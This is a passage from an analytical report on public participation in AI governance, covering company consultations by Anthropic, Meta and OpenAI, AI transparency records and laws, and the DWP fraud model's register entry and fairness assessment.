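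The clearest difference between the two cities is that San Diego's police needed the council to vote on permission every year, whereas Amsterdam's officials could proceed after the panel's letter without asking elected politicians. Even so, a compulsory vote is a weaker safeguard than a duty to respond. San Diego's council renewed permission in December 2025 although the board's recommendations were still unmet, and in April the board repeated many of them. If the police had been required to answer each recommendation in writing before the vote, councillors would at least have known which ones they were setting aside.

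These powers are of little use to volunteers who are short of time. San Diego's board had 90 days to respond whether it was reviewing a single model of drone or a network of 500 cameras, and a lack of response counted as permission to proceed. A city that wants useful advice could let staff approve minor equipment under general rules, pay board members or give them a researcher, and pause the 90-day period while a department's paperwork is incomplete.

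## What have AI companies done with public panels?

AI companies have mostly asked the public how a chatbot should behave, whereas Amsterdam and San Diego asked residents to review particular systems that the city used or wanted to use. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each consulted about a thousand people or more, and the answers have influenced some rules and product designs. Very little of this is oversight, because participants did not examine a finished product in use or question the people responsible for it.

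### Commercial labs in 2022

Before these exercises, AI companies seldom involved the public. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. Most could list methods of public participation but knew little about their employer's use of them. Companies that consulted outsiders generally chose subject experts.

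The interviewees liked the idea of participation and gave practical reasons why it was rare. Building a relationship with a community takes money and time, and few of their colleagues had the skills. No team was responsible for it, and staff who took it on got little recognition. One interviewee thought that publishing a method could give away intellectual property. Another said that five years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue. Participation was harder with general-purpose models because participants could not picture a specific use. One company had gathered members of the public to discuss AI models in general and found the discussion too unfocused to be useful.

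An employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a company could treat a conversation with a few Black people as proof that it was being fair. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such behaviour was. But many of the interviewees already had an interest in participation, so the typical company probably did even less. Groves and colleagues concluded that the projects gave participants no power to decide anything.

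### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, let members of the public write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. The company had compiled its own list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers produced a second list and trained a model on it.

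1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
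3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
4. Software divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups.
5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
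6. They trained a model to prefer answers that fitted these principles, and trained an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's constitution.

In the fourth step, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, above the cut-off of 0.723. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so a statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would have the support of about 83% of all participants, but it would score only 0.57 and fail.

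*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because it protects a minority that votes differently enough to form its own group. It does much less for a minority spread across both groups, as people with a particular disability could easily be. If such a minority makes up a tenth of each group and all of its members reject a statement that 95% of everyone else supports, agreement is 85.5% in each group and the score is 0.731, which is high enough for the statement to enter the constitution.

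The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they expected training to work best if the two documents were similar. This was sensible engineering, but it had no democratic basis, since the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's were included.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. It did about as well as the other model in tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters saw little difference in how harmless the two models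 were. The gap between the models' scores implies that raters would judge one less harmful in about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

The comparison was fair because the two models differed only in their constitutions. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences. They also had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this. Their best evidence was a set of examples. In one, both models were asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public's model explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

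The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic was free to ignore it. In March 2024, the company reported in the Claude 3 model card that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research. The public therefore influenced a real product, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has consulted the public more often than the other two companies. Its Community Forums use deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, read background material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs the forums. Meta describes the results of three forums on AI in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, all updated in March 2026.

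| Forum | Participants | Countries | Effects on products that Meta names |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Notices to users, handling of chatbot memory, a more neutral default style |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | None |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | None |

In 2023 participants considered 38 proposals, including whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, imitate human emotion or take part in a romantic relationship. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that Meta invited to observe, reports that participants met for two sessions of about three hours each. Software moderated the groups and limited each contribution to 45 seconds. Some groups sat in silence because members did not know they could give up their remaining time, but the observer also heard thoughtful exchanges.

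*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) goes too far in calling the participants highly representative of their countries. Only about a third of the people the polling company interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited turned up, so roughly 13% of those interviewed would have ended up in a discussion. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI. Comparing participants' attitudes with those of a control group of 1,108 people was a good way to measure the effect of the discussions, but everyone in the control group had also volunteered, so the comparison cannot show how volunteers differ from people who were not interested.

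After the event, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country. A company that sells AI may welcome this change for reasons unrelated to governance. But the discussions were not simply promotional, because the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by over 11 points in Spain and the United States.

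Meta controlled much of the agenda. It selected the four countries, set the topics with the Stanford team, and reviewed the results internally. The effects it names are plausible but hard to verify, because Meta says the forum "informed" or "guided" its choices without saying what it would otherwise have done. For example, participants overwhelmingly supported letting chatbots use past conversations as long as users knew about it. Meta might well have built such a chatbot anyway, since one that remembers its users is also commercially attractive. Meta is more specific about an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality. In *Community Forums at Meta*, it credits that forum with a direct role in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build virtual worlds on its platform.

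The 2025 forum also involved Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. It was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks, and were more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Cohere's chief AI officer replied that these views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which does not commit the company to any change.

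The Stanford lab says that more companies will join a forum in 2026. It also scheduled an invitation-only symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, for industry leaders and experts in July 2026. The topics include accountability and transparency, but mainly as influences on whether people trust and adopt AI. Companies can use research on why people hesitate to use a product to improve it or just to sell more of it.

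### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports on a study of similar size. Participants in that study lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

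OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec.

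OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. An AI model generated new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to participants' own. Separately, a researcher read participants' explanations and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

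OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, accepting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which developers and users cannot override. It also identifies two areas where it did not adopt what participants wanted. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, these were political content tailored to particular people and erotica for adults.

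OpenAI had good reasons for caution. Someone who ranks a single political message cannot see the effect of a campaign sending ten million personalised ones, and the reviewers considered the risk of mass manipulation. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. But they had no chance to weigh these things, because the study showed them isolated answers and OpenAI did not bring its final proposals back to them. It could have explained its concerns to a hundred of the participants and asked them to reconsider. Meta's forums have faults, but they let people hear objections before giving a final opinion.

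OpenAI still presents this work as part of its plans. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of AI.

### Setting standards and checking products

The companies mostly asked people to propose standards, not to check whether a product met them. Anthropic's participants wrote principles, and the researchers later paid other people to compare the trained models. Meta's participants judged proposals about chatbots in general.

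OpenAI's participants came closest to checking a product, because one of the four answers they saw came from GPT-4o, which the company had released. But OpenAI chose the prompts and used the rankings to revise its rules, so the 80% agreement is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT followed those rules. A company's products may not meet the public's proposed standards even if the company adopts them all.

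*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with people's wishes from giving them collective control of it. Control depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions they can influence and how their input affects the outcome. The exercises at all three companies gave participants only narrow control. They could influence how a model answered questions, but not whether the company should release the model, what data it should be trained on or which of its faults the company should investigate.

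A genuine check need not cost much more. Anthropic could have invited back 100 of its 1,002 participants and asked each to judge ten of the trained model's conversations against the relevant principles. Those 1,000 judgements would have given a first measure of whether the model followed the public's constitution. If participants had also written some of their own prompts, they might have found faults the researchers had not considered. Written rules make this kind of checking easier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than the unpublished choices of paid raters.

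### Participation-washing and the case for early input

Critics suspect that companies consult the public mainly to look responsible. Sloane, Moss and colleagues, in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Work includes the use of people's data to train models without consent or pay, consultation includes one-off focus groups, and justice includes lasting relationships in which a community helps decide whether anyone should build a model at all. By this classification, all the company exercises were consultation. Contributing answers is also work, particularly if a company later uses them in training.

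In a 2020 version of their paper, Sloane and colleagues argue that good participation depends on its setting, whereas industry wants methods that work anywhere and at any scale. The companies' choice of participants supports this, because a thousand people recruited by a survey company are easier to count and replace than the members of a disability charity. *Participatory AI* reports a similar conflict between publics that a company can calculate and communities that define themselves.

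The companies' best reply is that early input can shape a product more than later criticism. A principle used in training can affect millions of conversations, whereas a complaint may fix only a single fault. Meta says it designed the 2023 forum to produce foundational guidance that it could apply to many later decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory projects, also says that early engagement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become entrenched. The practitioner survey by Kallina and colleagues suggests that developers usually consult outsiders too late to influence a system's purpose.

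This is a strong reason to consult people early, but not to consult them only then. Around 40% of the participants in Meta's 2023 forum had never used ChatGPT or anything similar. They could say what they hoped a chatbot would do, but not what it was like to depend on one for months. Some faults become visible only when a product has millions of users, and the companies' panels had ended by then.

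The charge of participation-washing fits some of the three companies better than others. It mostly doesn't fit Anthropic's experiment, because the researchers used the public's principles to train a model, though it would fit if the company used that experiment to advertise all its products as democratically governed. OpenAI changed some of its rules and disclosed that it had refused other proposals, which is hard to dismiss as mere appearance. Meta is the hardest to judge. It has named some effects of its 2023 forum, but by March 2026, 17 months after its 2024 forum, it had named none for the later event. Meta says that input on long-term questions can take time to influence products, which is reasonable, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the input is having a slow effect or none.

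The most convincing evidence against the charge would be a case in which a company made a change the public had asked for, even though it lost money or users as a result. None of the changes Meta lists is clearly of this kind.

### Has any company accepted a duty to respond?

Before consulting the public, none of the companies appears to have accepted a duty to respond. Meta had no prior agreement with participants about follow-up to its 2023 forum, and Democracy Technologies found that some were confused about why the company was consulting them and what it would do with the results. A government that convenes such a panel usually agrees at least to consider the recommendations, and voters can punish it for ignoring them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, agreed that it was fair to ask whether a company was committed to using the results.

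After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it was using the results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The lab also planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. This is more than most consultations offer, but the calls would leave no public record that a journalist could check. Meta's page on the 2023 forum discusses a few themes without going through the 38 proposals. A table listing each proposal, its level of support, Meta's decision and the reason would fit on three or four pages.

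OpenAI has come closest to publishing recommendations it rejected, since it disclosed that it had set some proposals aside and described the two main areas. However, OpenAI's researchers and software turned participants' rankings and explanations into proposals, and participants could not check whether a wish had been left out at that stage. Anthropic's exercise is more transparent here because Huang and colleagues released the anonymised statements and votes, so anyone can see which ideas failed and by how much.

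Meta has accepted firmer obligations to its Oversight Board, which it set up in 2020 to review its decisions to remove posts or suspend users. It pledged to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board's members have included human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister, so it is not a lay panel. It can also make non-binding recommendations, and Meta was criticised for declining one to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had posted threats of violence against his opponents. Still, the board shows that a company can voluntarily let an outside body make some binding decisions. Promising to answer a public panel's recommendations in writing would be a much smaller commitment.

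## What is published about AI systems, and what can a reader learn from it?

Most people will never sit on a user panel, so what they can learn about an AI system depends largely on what its developer or operator publishes. The main kinds of record have different authors and readers, and only some are compulsory.

| Record | Author | Main readers | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whoever assembled a dataset | Engineers choosing data | Usually none |
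| Model card | The model's developer | Engineers and researchers | Usually none |
| System card | The developer of a leading AI model | Researchers, business customers, journalists | California requires some of the content |
| Impact assessment | The organisation planning to use a system | Its managers and regulators | Varies by country |
| Algorithm register entry | The public body using an algorithm | Residents, journalists, other officials | Mostly government policy |
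| EU database entry | The system's supplier and any public body using it | Regulators and the public | EU AI Act |

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and give its test results separately for different groups of people. Both formats were meant mainly for people building something with the data or the model.

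System cards are much longer, often more than a hundred pages. Developers of the most capable models publish these cards at release, which describe the model's safeguards and known faults and give the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A lay reader can learn what the developer tested and what worried it. But the developer chooses which results to include, and few outsiders could repeat the tests. A card also describes the model only as it was at release. If the benefits office built an advice chatbot on the model, the card would not show how often the chatbot gave applicants the wrong deadline.

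### The new laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of this reporting from developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model of this size, they must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. They can include this information in a system card.

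Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publicly explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, summarise the assessment results for each new model, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law limits "catastrophic" to risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

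Reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the public does not see them. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Illinois law has similar rules and also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

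These laws will help readers who want to know how a company handles extreme risks. They offer almost nothing to someone whose benefit payment is late, because a tool that scores benefit applications is far too small to count as a frontier model. The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is useful to authors and publishers but of equally little use to the benefit applicant.

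### Impact assessments

European data protection law requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data but does not require the organisation to publish it. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire that places an automated decision system on one of four impact levels, and must publish the result. Canada's federal government also launched a public register of its AI systems in November 2025.

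Under the EU AI Act, public bodies and some companies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets them reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. This saves work, but a reader may learn little from a privacy assessment about whether an applicant can appeal.

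### The EU database and the 2026 amendments

The EU database will eventually let anyone look up high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Only authorities will see the entries for policing, migration and similar uses.

Suppliers must register their systems, and public bodies must register their use of them. Private companies that only use a system do not have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on a trial version of the site. A job applicant could therefore find out that a hiring tool exists but not which private employers use it.

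The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each entry must contain. A supplier gives the system's purpose, a brief description of its inputs and logic, its status and, in most cases, its instructions for use. A public body adds summaries of its impact assessments. Entries don't have to state how many people the system affects or its error rate for each group, though the instructions may include accuracy figures.

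Some systems in these fields are exempt from the high-risk rules because their supplier judges that they pose no significant risk, for example when they only perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed to stop registering these systems but failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The final amendments instead removed two items from the registration form, the supplier's summary of its grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. Readers will still see which exemption a supplier claims, but they will not see its reasoning and so cannot dispute it, although a regulator can ask for the full assessment.

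Suppliers appear to have a duty to register high-risk AI systems before the law defines which systems are high-risk and before the registration database exists. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the duty formally applies. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The amendments also postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A public body with an older system may have until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules.

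### National registers

Anyone can already read entries in the Dutch and British registers. The Municipality of Amsterdam lists dozens of algorithms in the Dutch register, including models that predict groundwater levels and a tool that calculates how other income reduces a person's benefits. Each listing gives the algorithm's status, its impact assessments and the date of its last change.

The impact assessment field is blank for at least four algorithms that Amsterdam classes as "impactful" and lists as in use. One of them compares people's faces when they register with the authorities. Readers cannot tell from a blank field whether the city made an assessment. They also learn little from the dates on which entries changed, because dozens changed within the same nine days in September 2025 and the list does not show what changed.

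The British government requires central departments to publish entries under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and encourages other public bodies to do so. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also sets out exemptions.

### A British register entry, field by field

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to predict which requests are fraudulent, and officials check the ones it marks as high-risk. DWP's register entry for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, dates from 16 December 2025. The entry has 51 fields, and DWP withheld the contents of 17 under a section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement.

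| Fields | What a lay reader can conclude | What is missing or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | DWP scores requests for advances before paying them | When it began doing so |
| Website and contact email | Nothing | Both |
| Team, owner and suppliers | A DWP team runs the model without an outside supplier, and the team's head is responsible for it | The owner's name; the entry gives only a job title |
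| Purpose and benefits | DWP wants to reduce fraud | The model's cost, and its own share of any savings |
| Previous process and alternatives | DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment first | Any comparison with other options |
| Role in decisions and human review | An official makes each decision on a high-risk request, without knowing that the model referred it | How often officials refuse |
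| Frequency and scale | Nothing | Everything; withheld |
| Required training | DWP entered "N/A" | What officials learn about checking requests |
| Appeals | The usual process applies | Where and when to appeal, and whether claimants learn of a referral |
| Inputs and outputs | Claim data go in and a probability of fraud comes out | Which characteristics raise the probability |
| Model name, version and design | It sorts requests into high-risk and other | The version, and so whether the model has changed |
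| Performance | It finds fraud about three times as well as a random check | The rates behind this ratio |
| Training data | DWP used the outcomes of past requests | Their age, quantity and quality; withheld |
| Data in use | Universal Credit supplies the data | How DWP processes, stores and shares them; withheld |
| Sensitive characteristics and impact assessments | DWP has published a fairness assessment | Any full assessment of effects on claimants |
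| Risks and mitigations | DWP considers the model proportionate | Any specific risk |

DWP can reasonably hide the characteristics that raise a score, but it is harder to see how knowing the number of people the model scores would help fraudsters. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts that number at around one million in a year. DWP also withheld the model's name, even though it appears in the entry's title.

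Because the start date is missing, readers also cannot tell how long claimants went without this information. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* (2022) reports that the department's accounts for 2021–22 mentioned a trial of such a model, more than three years before the register entry appeared.

### What "three times more effective" leaves open

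A reader could easily misread the performance figure, because DWP doesn't publish the rate of fraud found by random checks or the rate among requests the model refers. If random checks find fraud in 1% of requests, a model three times as effective finds it in 3% of those it refers, and 97 of every 100 referrals are unnecessary. If the rates are 20% and 60%, only 40 of every 100 are unnecessary.

The fairness assessment linked from the entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives a more exact ratio of 2.9. It describes the comparison group as a mixture of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP probably took the same fraction of each category, which would produce a fair random sample, but readers have to work this out. The phrase cannot mean half of each, because if half the group were requests the model rated high-risk, the group's fraud rate would be at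 least half the model's, and the ratio could not exceed two. The figure also counts a referral as correct whenever an official refused payment, so any mistaken refusals make the model look better.

In its register entry, DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in advances. A summary of one of DWP's letters to Parliament, Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), gives estimates of £20–85 million for 2021/22 and £0–60 million for 2024/25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud might have fallen sharply or not at all. DWP may be comparing against an earlier period, but the entry does not identify one. In September 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, published a newer assessment of the model in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for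 Work and Pensions* (2026), but the entry has not been updated to mention it.

### Unequal referrals

The fairness assessment is the most useful document a reader can reach from the entry. It compares claimants in other age groups with those aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
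| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and officials refused about the same share of referred requests from both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore about 2.3 times as likely to have a request checked unnecessarily, meaning it was referred and then approved. For people aged 55 to 65, the figure must be above 2.8, because their referrals were also less often correct. The table omits people over 65 because they made up only 0.1% of the data, but the model referred them 49 times as often as the comparison group.

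DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Its register entry, published five months later, repeats the conclusion but not the promise. Because DWP also withheld the model's version, readers cannot tell from the entry whether it retrained the model.

An unnecessary referral typically delayed payment by only one day, though even a day can matter to someone with no money for food. That figure is a median, so it does not show how long the slowest cases took. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could measure, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its questions about the others. The assessment therefore does not show whether there were differences by sex or ethnicity.

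The IMA, a public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reports that DWP showed it classified material (IMA, 2026). The material assured the IMA that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. This evidence is better than DWP's word alone, but other people cannot examine it. Removing nationality from a model also does not ensure equal treatment, as Amsterdam found with Slimme Check.

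### What a record needs to support a challenge

Publishing a document does not necessarily inform people. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) draw on earlier research that calls transparency "nominal" if people cannot understand or use what an organisation releases. They argue that transparency should connect to people's lives and enable them to act.

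For an applicant who wants to challenge the invented benefits tool, action means showing that the tool affected her, that something is wrong with it, and that a particular person or office must respond. To help her, a record would need to contain:

1. **Purpose.** If the office states that scores only select applications for checking, she can object when an investigator uses one as a reason to refuse payment.
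2. **Legal basis.** Her adviser needs to know which law the office relies on before arguing that it has gone beyond its powers. DWP's entry does not cite one for the model.
3. **People affected.** The office should publish how many applications it scores and flags, and which groups the applicants belong to.
4. **Error rates by group.** These should include the actual numbers, since a ratio can conceal whether 40 or 97 of every 100 flags are unnecessary.
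5. **Changes since the last version.** A dated list would show whether the office had repaired a fault. Yearly reports, like those San Diego requires for surveillance technology, are one way to keep it current.
6. **Reasons for stopping.** Amsterdam's entry for Slimme Check omits them, so an applicant elsewhere could not cite it against a similar tool.
7. **A contact.** This should be a role and an address that someone checks. DWP also entered "N/A" for the contact in another of its entries, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*.
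8. **A way to appeal.** She needs the deadline, the place to write to, and confirmation that the tool flagged her.

DWP's entry and fairness assessment together provide the first item and parts of the third, fourth, seventh and eighth. All eight would fit on two pages for the benefits tool, and the office could publish them without revealing how much each answer adds to the score.

### Records written by the public

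Operators can only publish faults they know about, and people affected by a system may know of others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people report bad experiences with a particular system to an administrator, who looks for patterns over time and acts when certain ones appear. The administrator could be the operator, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside group.

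Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so readers cannot learn from them how any one system treats its users. The American consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from studying the complaints together.

Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which is used to detect problems that appear unusually often. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the combined reports helped show that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues know of no comparable public system in mainstream use for AI.

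Suppose that shift workers make up 10% of the benefits tool's applicants but file 25 of the first 100 complaints. If all applicants were equally likely to complain, shift workers would file 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Twenty-five is five standard deviations above that average, and a count at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 75,000 times.

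### Unequal willingness to complain

This result is strong evidence that shift workers complain more often, but not that the tool treats them worse. If they had problems as often as everyone else but were three times as likely to report one, they would file 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% of the complaints. A union that hands out the complaint form could easily cause such a difference.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If foreign applicants also made up 10% of the total, and each had three times as many problems as other applicants but was a third as likely to report them, they would file 10 of every 100 complaints, and the administrator would see nothing unusual. People who depend on the office for their rent, or worry about their immigration status, have good reasons not to complain.

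One remedy is to assume a limit on how much willingness to report can vary. If shift workers are at most 1.5 times as likely as others to report the same problem, equal treatment would produce at most about 14 complaints on average, and 25 would still be three standard deviations higher. If the limit is twice as likely, the expected number could be as high as 18, and 25 is no longer so surprising. The administrator cannot tell from the complaints which limit is right, and would have to check a random sample of applications from both groups, including those of people who never complained.

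### Testing as reports arrive

An administrator will want to check for patterns every week instead of waiting for the hundredth complaint, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has a risk of about 19% if the administrator repeats it at ten equally spaced points as the data accumulate. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is almost certain.

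Sequential tests avoid this problem. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each complaint from a shift worker multiplies the score by 2.5, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 5/6. If shift workers really file 10% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the administrator checks it.

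If shift workers instead file a quarter of the complaints, the score rises quickly. It would be about 28 after they had filed nine of the first 36, and the administrator could start investigating without waiting for the other 64. The multipliers must be fixed in advance. Someone watching 20 groups at once would need a much higher threshold, such as 400, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The test also does not correct for some groups being more willing to complain than others.

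An outside group could run such a scheme without the office's permission, but it would need to know that shift workers make up 10% of applicants. If the office does not publish a breakdown of its applicants, the group can count complaints but cannot tell whether 25 is too many.

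## Does publishing records make operators answer for their systems?

A duty to publish can lead to a correction only through several steps. The operator has to publish the record, including the parts that embarrass it. Someone outside has to find and understand it. That person then needs a court, a regulator, a newspaper or an elected body that can put pressure on the operator. Researchers have counted records carefully but rarely measured who reads them, so there is good evidence on the early steps but little on the later ones.

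### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The best-studied publication requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

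The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's ratio is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

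In Wright and colleagues' study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using identical software, only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers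 that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so practice may differ in shops and warehouses. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emails to applicants.

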